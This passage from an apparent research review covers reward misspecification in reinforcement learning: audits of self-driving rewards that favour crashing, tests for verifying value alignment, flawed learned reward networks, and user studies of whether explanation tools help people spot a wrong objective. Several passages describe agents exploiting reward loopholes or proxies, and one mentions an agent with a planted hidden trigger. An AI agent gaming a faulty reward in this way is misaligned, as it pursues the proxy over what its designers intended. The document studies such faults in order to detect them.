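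Khattar and colleagues report that calibrating the verifier helped in some settings, as did choosing among candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, instead of always taking the top one. In the example, random choice would stop the robot from picking the same overrated action every time, but it would also make the robot pass over the best action more often.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

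Engineers can catch some faults before training by reading the reward formula. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight checks. Failing one of the first four indicates a fault, while failing one of the last four is only a warning. The team applied the checks to rewards from 19 publications on self-driving cars and examined ten of these in detail, usually with help from the original researchers.

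| Check | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward prescribe how to drive, without a guarantee that this is harmless? | 13 of 19 clearly contained shaping |
| Preference order | Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | How many crashes does it accept? | All 9 accepted far too many |
| Loopholes | Does it encourage a bad habit that the car has learned? | One case, in a racing game |
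| Missing goals | Does it leave out an outcome people care about? | No count |
| Overlapping terms | Does it count one outcome twice? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did designers adjust it until the car drove well? | All 8 whose authors described the process |
| Incomplete description | Does the publication leave out part of the task? | 9 of 10 |

Some of the shaping terms penalized changing lanes and steering away from straight ahead. Staying in lane and driving straight are reasonable habits, but a car sometimes has to change lanes to avoid an erratic driver. None of the eight closely examined papers with clear shaping separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether those terms could change the best policy.

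For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Most people would prefer the parked car. The researchers could calculate both returns for nine reward functions, and seven gave the crash the higher score. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply.

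The reward published with the driving simulator CARLA, for example, gives 1 point per metre of progress and deducts at most 0.00002 points for collision damage, so a total wreck cancels only 0.02 mm of progress. It deducts another 2 points for leaving the lane. On a one-kilometre trip, staying parked scores 0 points, crashing scores 501 and arriving safely scores 1,003.

A car trained on this reward still has good reason to arrive safely rather than crash on purpose, because a collision ends the trip and a crash halfway forfeits about 500 points. The fault matters when a safe trip is unlikely, for example in thick fog, because the reward favours setting off even if the car is certain to crash halfway.

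### The crash rate a reward accepts

The third check calculates how often a car could crash before the reward would favour leaving it parked. Let p be the probability of a safe trip. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{safe}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}},$$

where G is the return for each outcome. Above this value of p, the reward favours driving.

One of the two rewards that passed the second check was for a car crossing a junction. It deducts 0.01 points for each 0.2-second step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that a car that never moves runs out of time after 20 seconds.

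| Outcome | Time penalty | Other reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe crossing | 20 steps, −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Crash halfway | 10 steps, −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Never moves | 100 steps, −1 | 0 | −1 |

The equation gives

$$p=\frac{-1-(-10.1)}{0.8-(-10.1)}=\frac{9.1}{10.9}\approx 0.835.$$

The reward therefore favours driving even if the car crashes in almost one in six crossings. At p = 0.835, the car makes about 5.06 safe crossings per crash. Including the half-crossing before the crash, it travels about 5.56 crossings per collision. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car crashes about once every 0.11 km.

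Under the more cautious of the two rewards, a collision about every kilometre is acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the collision rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, which implies that those drivers travel about 2,000 km per collision. The junction reward's collision penalty would have to rise from 10 points to about 180,000 to set the same standard as those drivers.

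The comparison is somewhat unfair to the junction reward because the figures for human drivers cover all kinds of road and count only collisions reported to the police, while junctions are among the more dangerous places to drive. Even so, the choice of roads alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

The result also depends on the time limit. The junction study used 60 seconds where buildings or vehicles blocked the view. With that limit and the other assumptions unchanged, a car that never moves loses 3 points, so it scores no better than one that crashes every 47 metres. The reward is therefore more tolerant of crashes at the junctions where caution matters most. Discounting has less effect. Knox and colleagues left it out, but a discount factor of 0.99 per step would change the original 0.11 km to only about 0.14 km.

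A severe collision penalty could teach an untrained driving policy never to move. Knox and colleagues write that engineers can avoid this by starting training with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. MacGlashan and colleagues raised their two-legged robot's falling penalty in the same way. Engineers could also begin with a policy that already drives fairly well.

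Knox and colleagues audited reward formulas and did not train any cars to test them. In most of the papers with shaping that they examined closely, the original researchers had judged their cars by measures other than return, so it is hard to tell whether collisions came from the reward or from poor training. Knox and colleagues suggest investigating a particular fault by calculating the return for a recorded drive, then for the same drive with only the fault removed. If the faulty drive scores higher, the reward probably encourages the fault.

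They found no dramatic loopholes in the driving studies, and they suspect this is because designers had tuned the rewards by trial and error until the obvious ones disappeared. But tuning may leave less obvious faults, and it fits the reward to one algorithm and one length of training. The racing car's reward had a milder loophole. Its designers reported that the car failed to take the best line because the reward kept it near the centre of the track.

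### A driver's test for robots

An engineer can also test a finished robot with a few well-chosen questions. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this to a driving test. They call a policy π ε-aligned with a person's reward R if

$$V_R^*(s)-V_R^{\pi}(s)\le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every state } s,$$

where V* is the best possible expected return from that state and V^π is what the policy achieves. The aim is to check this with as few questions as possible, without having to work out the robot's exact reward.

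Suppose a robot car's reward function depends only on travel time and on passing too close to other cars. The examiner asks whether the robot would make a close pass to save 10 seconds, and whether it would wait 60 seconds to avoid one. It should answer no to both. These answers show that its reward function treats a close pass as equivalent to a delay of between 10 and 60 seconds. If every value in that range leads to driving that the examiner considers best, the robot passes the test.

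Brown and colleagues proved that a test of this kind can establish exact alignment if the robot acts optimally for its own reward and that reward is a weighted sum of features the examiner knows. In one grid world, the robot was supposed to reach a green cell by a short route and stay out of the water. Two questions about preferred routes were enough to verify any robot that met the proof's conditions.

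However, many trained controllers can only choose actions and cannot compare whole routes. Checking such a controller's actions in selected states can't prove exact alignment, since a policy that chooses at random may act correctly once and wrongly the next time. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of selecting the states. The most accurate used states along a few highly informative routes and was nearly perfect in their grid worlds. Picking states where a mistake would have serious consequences required many more tests, partly because several such states often tested the same thing.

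Another test of the method used a driving simulation and did not require writing down the examiner's reward. A program collected preferences between pairs of routes, then selected a short test from them. With simulated answers, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one used only six of the original 100 questions. In a pilot with real people's answers, accuracy was 72%.

The "robots" in the driving experiment were sets of reward weights, not trained cars. The results therefore show how well the test identifies a wrong reward, but not how well it would do so in a policy with other faults. The test assumes that the robot acts optimally, which an incompletely trained robot does not, so a poorly trained car could fail even with the right reward. A car with the wrong reward could also pass if it gave sensible answers to the few questions asked.

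Choosing the environment can make a test much more powerful. Brown and colleagues proved that two specially constructed environments are enough to check alignment to within ε across every environment with the same states and reward. The theorem assumes that the examiner can construct any environment and read the robot's whole policy in each, and that the robot acts optimally. Amin and Singh needed a number of environments that grows with the size of the problem, because they wanted to recover the reward itself.

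### Looking inside a learned reward

When a neural network supplies the reward, engineers can examine it before training a policy on it. They then don't have to work out whether a bad policy came from a bad reward or from poor training. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) also argues that a goal is often simpler than the behaviour needed to achieve it, so the reward network may be easier to understand than the policy.

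In the first experiment, an agent had to reach a goal block in a small grid, and the goal disappeared from view when the agent covered it. A network learned the reward from images taken before and after each move. The correct reward was 1 point if the agent had covered the goal.

Michaud and colleagues calculated how strongly each pixel affected the network's output. The "before" image had almost no influence, although the correct rule uses it to locate the goal. They suspected that the network gave a point whenever no goal was visible in the "after" image.

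They tested this with artificial images. When they removed the goal, the network gave about 1 point, although the agent had reached nothing. When they showed two goals with the agent on one of them, it gave about 0 instead of 1. With many goals, the output was negative. These tests are much stronger evidence than the pixel map alone, because they show what happens when the suspected cause changes.

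Policies trained on the faulty reward did almost as well as those trained on the true one, even in a new grid with two goals. The network gave about 0 for reaching a goal there and slightly less for every other move, so reaching a goal was still the best choice. The fault would matter if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because an agent trained on the learned reward would head for that object and earn a true reward of zero.

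The same problem came up in two Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out blocks, the network's output depended mainly on the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it depended on the score on the screen, which changed as soon as the player earned a point. Christiano and colleagues had blacked out the score in their games to prevent this. When Michaud and colleagues removed it, the Seaquest reward became much noisier. They trained policies on these learned rewards and compared the policies' true scores with those of policies trained on the true reward.

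| Game | Score on screen | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Visible | 360 | 142 |
| Breakout | Removed | 259 | 90 |
| Seaquest | Visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 |

The Seaquest policy trained on the learned reward achieved 58% of the result with the true reward when the score was hidden, and 41% when it was visible. The table doesn't include the spread across training runs, so this difference is not evidence of an improvement. But an engineer who saw only the map of important pixels would probably have predicted a much worse result with the score hidden.

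Reward functions are hard to interpret because a large change in their output, such as doubling it everywhere, may leave the best policy the same, while a small change can alter it. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, try to remove some of the differences that don't affect the best policy by converting a learned reward into a simpler, equivalent one before displaying it. They report that the result is often much easier to understand. An engineer would still have to decide whether the simplified reward expresses the intended goal.

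### Physical robots

No explanation tool in these studies found a reward bias in a physical robot. Michaud and colleagues worked with grids and video games, and Bora found the humanoid's faults in simulation by measuring its movements and analysing the reward formulas.

*RoboReward* (Lee and Wagenmaker, 2026) reports the closest result on hardware. They built a dataset of real robot recordings and trained models to judge from images and text how well a robot had done its task. They then used one of these models to supply the reward for reinforcement learning on real robots. The robots learned better than with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model, but not as well as with rewards from people.

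The new reward produced a measured improvement on physical robots, but this does not show that the robots had learned to exploit the earlier one. A noisy reward can slow learning without favouring any particular wrong behaviour. To distinguish noise from exploitation, researchers could have people review the attempts that the earlier reward model scored highly and check whether one kind of failure became more common during training.

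## Studies of whether explanations help people spot a wrong objective

A person using an explanation tool still has to look at a chart, graph or recording and recognise that the controller is pursuing the wrong objective. Experimenters have rarely tested this exact skill, and most have instead tested related ones, such as choosing the better of two game-playing agents or working out which reward an agent prioritises.

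### A short film of the decisive moments

The simplest way to explain a policy is to show a recording of it at work, but most of a long recording is uneventful. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, wrote a program that finds the moments when the choice of action matters most and joins them into a short film. It scores each state s by its importance,

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a),$$

which is the gap in expected return between the best and worst available actions. For a self-driving car, a motorway exit scores high because missing it causes a long delay. A choice between two streets that lead to the same place equally quickly scores close to zero.

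In the experiments, the program ran an agent 50 times in a simulator and kept the five highest-scoring moments that were at least 50 steps apart. Each clip lasted 40 steps and included the steps just before and after the chosen moment.

Amir and Amir tested the films on three Pac-Man players that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Forty people watched pairs of films with the score hidden and picked the player they would want to play on their behalf, earning 10 cents for each correct choice. Their odds of picking the better player were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best player with the worst, possibly because the best one took more visible risks early. In a second experiment with 48 people, a version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids similar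 clips helped people tell the two weaker players apart.

The players differed only in how long they had trained, so the experiments tested whether people recognise skill. A highly skilled player trained on the wrong reward could look just as impressive.

### What the film leaves out

A bias may affect only decisions that score low on the importance formula. For example, a streaming controller might request a slightly blurrier picture than it should whenever its buffer is comfortably full.

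| Moment | Expected return, best action | Expected return, worst action | Importance | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer nearly empty | 40 | −20 | 60 | 5% |
| Buffer comfortably full | 52 | 49 | 3 | 95% |

All five clips would centre on a nearly empty buffer, where this controller behaves well. A viewer might glimpse the blur in the surrounding steps but couldn't tell that it affects 95% of decisions. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a summary should also convey how often situations occur. The problem is smaller for a constant fault. For example, any clip of Bora's humanoid on rough ground would have shown its twisted waist.

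The importance score also depends on the reward that may be wrong, as does the similar formula Metis uses to choose its training examples. If that reward gives too little weight to stalls, the film tends to leave them out.

Other researchers have criticised the choice of moments. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that in a small version of Pac-Man, the formula picks positions right next to food, where a player would not need guidance. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the selected clips as representing an agent's best performance, and proposes additional criteria meant to show the agent's limitations too.

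*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) compares two agents by showing moments when they would act differently. People identified the better agent more successfully with this method than with HIGHLIGHTS. An operator who already has a trusted controller could use it to compare a new controller with the trusted one.

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) instead uses a language model to write a summary of a log of 50 complete episodes, so the summary also draws on ordinary moments. People preferred these summaries to HIGHLIGHTS videos and identified agents from them at least as well. However, the log includes the reward collected so far, so the language model might describe an exploit that earns high reward as good performance.

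### Working out an agent's priorities

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) examined objectives more directly in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained agents on different rewards and asked people what each agent prioritised. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. After exclusions, 127 people judged agents driving on a simulated motorway and 159 judged agents playing Pac-Man. The motorway study used four cars with different rewards.

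| Car | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Rightmost lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritized, or that it was indifferent between them. They saw eight moments for each car and five for each Pac-Man player. Half of the groups saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, and the other half saw randomly chosen ones. Within each half, one group watched video clips and the other saw still images with bar charts of the expected reward from each source.

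The bar charts significantly improved participants' accuracy in both environments. HIGHLIGHTS did better than random clips only in Pac-Man. Adding it to the bar charts made no significant difference overall, though it may have helped when two priorities were close. The next table shows how often participants recognised that the Fast and Furious agent prioritised speed over lane changes, and that one Pac-Man agent prioritised eating ghosts over eating ordinary pills.

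| Display | Fast and Furious | Ghost-eating player |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with bar charts | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments with bar charts | 55% | 31% |

Guessing among the three possible answers would be right 33% of the time. Only the two motorway groups with bar charts did better, so people often missed a close priority even with a chart of expected rewards.

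The experiment probably also overstates how useful the charts are. For Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the charts displayed. They suggest that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well.

The motorway charts also showed only the three positive rewards, leaving out the 3 points deducted for a crash, which also ended the episode. Knox and colleagues' audit of driving rewards suggests that the crash penalty is the most important number to check. Participants were asked to identify the priorities, so the results don't show whether they would have recognised a dangerous one.

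A follow-up, *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023), added pairs of clips to the charts. One clip shows what happens after the agent's chosen action, and the other shows what would have happened after its second choice. In one study, 90 people each saw only charts, only clips, or both together. In another, 50 people saw all three types of explanation. In both studies, people gave more correct answers with charts and clips together than with either alone.

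### A fault that eight people noticed

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward charts on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had majored in computer science or taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. One group saw only the game. The others also saw reward charts, saliency maps (pictures that mark which inputs influenced the agent) or both.

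Afterwards, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who had seen both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither.

The agent also had a fault that nobody had planted. Its reward charts showed large expected penalties for damaging friendly units, even when it was about to attack an enemy. Yet the trained agent seemed to attack friendly units only when it had no alternative. Only eight of the roughly 60 participants who saw the reward charts pointed out the discrepancy, and none of the other participants did.

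Anderson and colleagues traced the fault to the training algorithm. It estimated the value of the policy used during training, which sometimes attacked friendly units at random to explore. The random attacks stopped after training, but the estimates still included the reward lost to them. The charts therefore showed a side effect of training, and someone who took it for an excessive penalty would have reduced the penalty instead of fixing the algorithm.

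More information did not always help. Before seeing each explanation, participants predicted the agent's next target. At three of the 14 decision points, the group with both kinds of explanation made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined.

### Telling whether an update made things worse

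An operator who has retrained a controller needs to know whether the new version is better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this judgment with 280 online participants. An agent moved around a small board, earning 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for each step. Participants knew these values.

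In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected moves they disagreed with. The program then proposed replacing the agent's policy with the one that matched the most corrections so far, chosen from a set trained in advance on different rewards. An update could therefore follow the participant's advice and still introduce the wrong priorities.

Three groups saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board where they had made their corrections, one on a random board, and one on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A fourth group received each update automatically, and 65% of those updates raised the average score across 18 boards.

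When an update lowered the average score, people who saw the board with the largest difference correctly rejected the update 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the familiar board did so 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance, even though the researchers had told everyone that updates could be harmful. The group that saw the familiar board was better at recognising improvements on that board, identifying 89.8% of them, compared with 77.7% for the group that saw the board with the largest difference.

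This is good evidence that the choice of scene affects whether people notice a bad update. The result is harder to apply to a suspect reward, because the program used the true scoring formula to find the most revealing board. An operator who had that formula could compare the two policies' average scores instead. If the operator had only a faulty proxy, the program would pick the board where the proxy scores differed most, which might not show the harm.

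### Experiments with planted faults and unusual goals

Other studies from 2025 and 2026 gave people agents with known faults or unusual goals. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), 100 online participants used explanations to work out which of four goals a Pac-Man agent had been trained to pursue. The goals included eating dots, surviving and losing a life. People who used SARFA, a feature attribution method, consistently mistook one goal for another. This supports the earlier argument that a list of important inputs does not reveal an objective. The task was easier than a real audit because participants chose from a list of possible goals.

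In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), thirteen people with some knowledge of computing and AI tried to find a planted fault, an event that triggered a change in an agent's behaviour. Eight could use drop-down menus to search for clips of particular situations, and five watched HIGHLIGHTS videos. The groups were too small for a reliable comparison, and the fault was a hidden trigger rather than a flawed reward.

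*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 70 people without AI expertise tried to identify which features of an agent's surroundings had led it to fail. The trial tested how well people diagnose a single decision, which may be wrong for reasons unrelated to the reward.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) reports the experiment closest to a reward audit, in which a real robot arm with a misaligned learned reward asked people to demonstrate the correct movement. In one condition, the robot first acted on its current reward to show them what went wrong. In another, an explanation named the features on which it needed help. The researchers then learned a new reward from each person's demonstrations and used the true reward to score the movements that the new reward selected. This score measures whether the person's help repaired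 the reward, regardless of their opinion of the explanation. But naming the features gives people much of the diagnosis, so the comparison does not show how often they would find the fault themselves.

### Feeling informed and being right

People's confidence in an explanation, or satisfaction with it, often doesn't match how much it helps them. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), twenty people saw two summaries of how a team of agents worked together, one made up of a policy graph for each agent and the other a new kind of summary. Participants answered questions about coordination better with the new summary but showed only a limited preference for it. The researchers suggest that the graphs' familiar flowchart layout may have appealed to people even though it showed coordination less clearly.

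The same gap appears in several of the other studies.

| Study | Correct answers | Confidence or satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Amir and Amir, medium-difficulty comparison | Better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips | No difference in confidence |
| Septon and colleagues (2022), motorway | Better with reward charts | No difference in either |
| Septon and colleagues (2023) | Better with charts and clips together | No significant difference in either |
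| Solomon and colleagues, harmful updates | 72.7% with the most different board, 42.0% with the familiar one | Satisfaction of 4.90 and 4.98 out of 7 |

Participants in the study by Solomon and colleagues rated the familiar board higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. The rating was reasonable, since they could see their own corrections take effect, but seeing this didn't help them judge the policy elsewhere.

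People's decisions about whether to rely on an agent can be more informative than their ratings of it. At the end of that study, participants chose whether they or the agent would play for a cash bonus. Among participants who had seen the most different boards, those who let the agent play had better agents than those who played themselves. The other groups showed no such difference, so their trust was not closely related to the agent's quality.

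None of these studies tested network operators or robot engineers on controllers they run. Most tested online workers or students on games or small grids. Professionals would know what normal behaviour looks like, so they might spot a fault sooner, but they might also have grown used to the fault.

### When the designers get the reward wrong

When Knox and colleagues audited driving rewards, they knew of no research on the consequences of designing rewards by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues then studied 30 people as they designed rewards. Eighteen were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, and the rest were master's students and advanced undergraduates. All had used reinforcement learning in research, studied its methods or passed a course that covered it in depth.

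Each participant had an hour to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The goal was to keep the agent from being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 whenever the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise would have expressed the goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants added rewards or penalties to guide the agent.

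Booth and colleagues computed the optimal policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it achieved the goal as well as possible. This check distinguishes a faulty reward from poor training, as in Jueng's pit example. Twenty-five of the 30 rewards passed when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners, so the other 16 (53%) failed to encode the task.

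One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, which earns about 0.3 points per step, even though the order of the rewards seems sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps away and the agent eats for ten steps before it gets thirsty. The walk to the food earns 2.7 points, eating earns 10, and the walk back, hungry and thirsty, loses 9. The trip earns 3.7 points over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, even if the agent never gets thirsty on the way to the food.

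Most participants (83%) talked about how good or bad each state was. Only 30% mentioned the total reward over time, which is what the agent maximises. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the faulty rewards.

They also found that 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfitted their reward, meaning they had tuned it to one algorithm or group of settings. The 22 were those who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. The researchers counted a reward as overfitted if, with any of three standard algorithms, one of the participant's earlier attempts produced 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or four more per episode. Because this threshold is low and there were several comparisons per person, some of the 15 cases may be due to chance.

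Some differences between participants' earlier and submitted rewards are large. With one of the standard algorithms, one participant's earlier reward led to 138,092 steps without hunger, while the submitted reward led to 1,031. A separate computer experiment with 5,196 rewards also supports the general finding. When the discount factor was changed from 0.99 to 0.8, the old and new rankings of the rewards had a correlation of only 0.07.

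Booth and colleagues suggest testing whether explanations such as reward decomposition would help designers. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers another aid, a score for how well a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's preferences. According to the paper, the score can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

Any such aid also needs to show designers the situations where a faulty reward fails. In Booth and colleagues' study, the program drew one of 12 layouts each time a participant trained an agent. Most of the faulty rewards failed in the four layouts that put food and water in opposite corners. Someone who trained only three agents, the required minimum, had about a 30% chance of never seeing any of those four.
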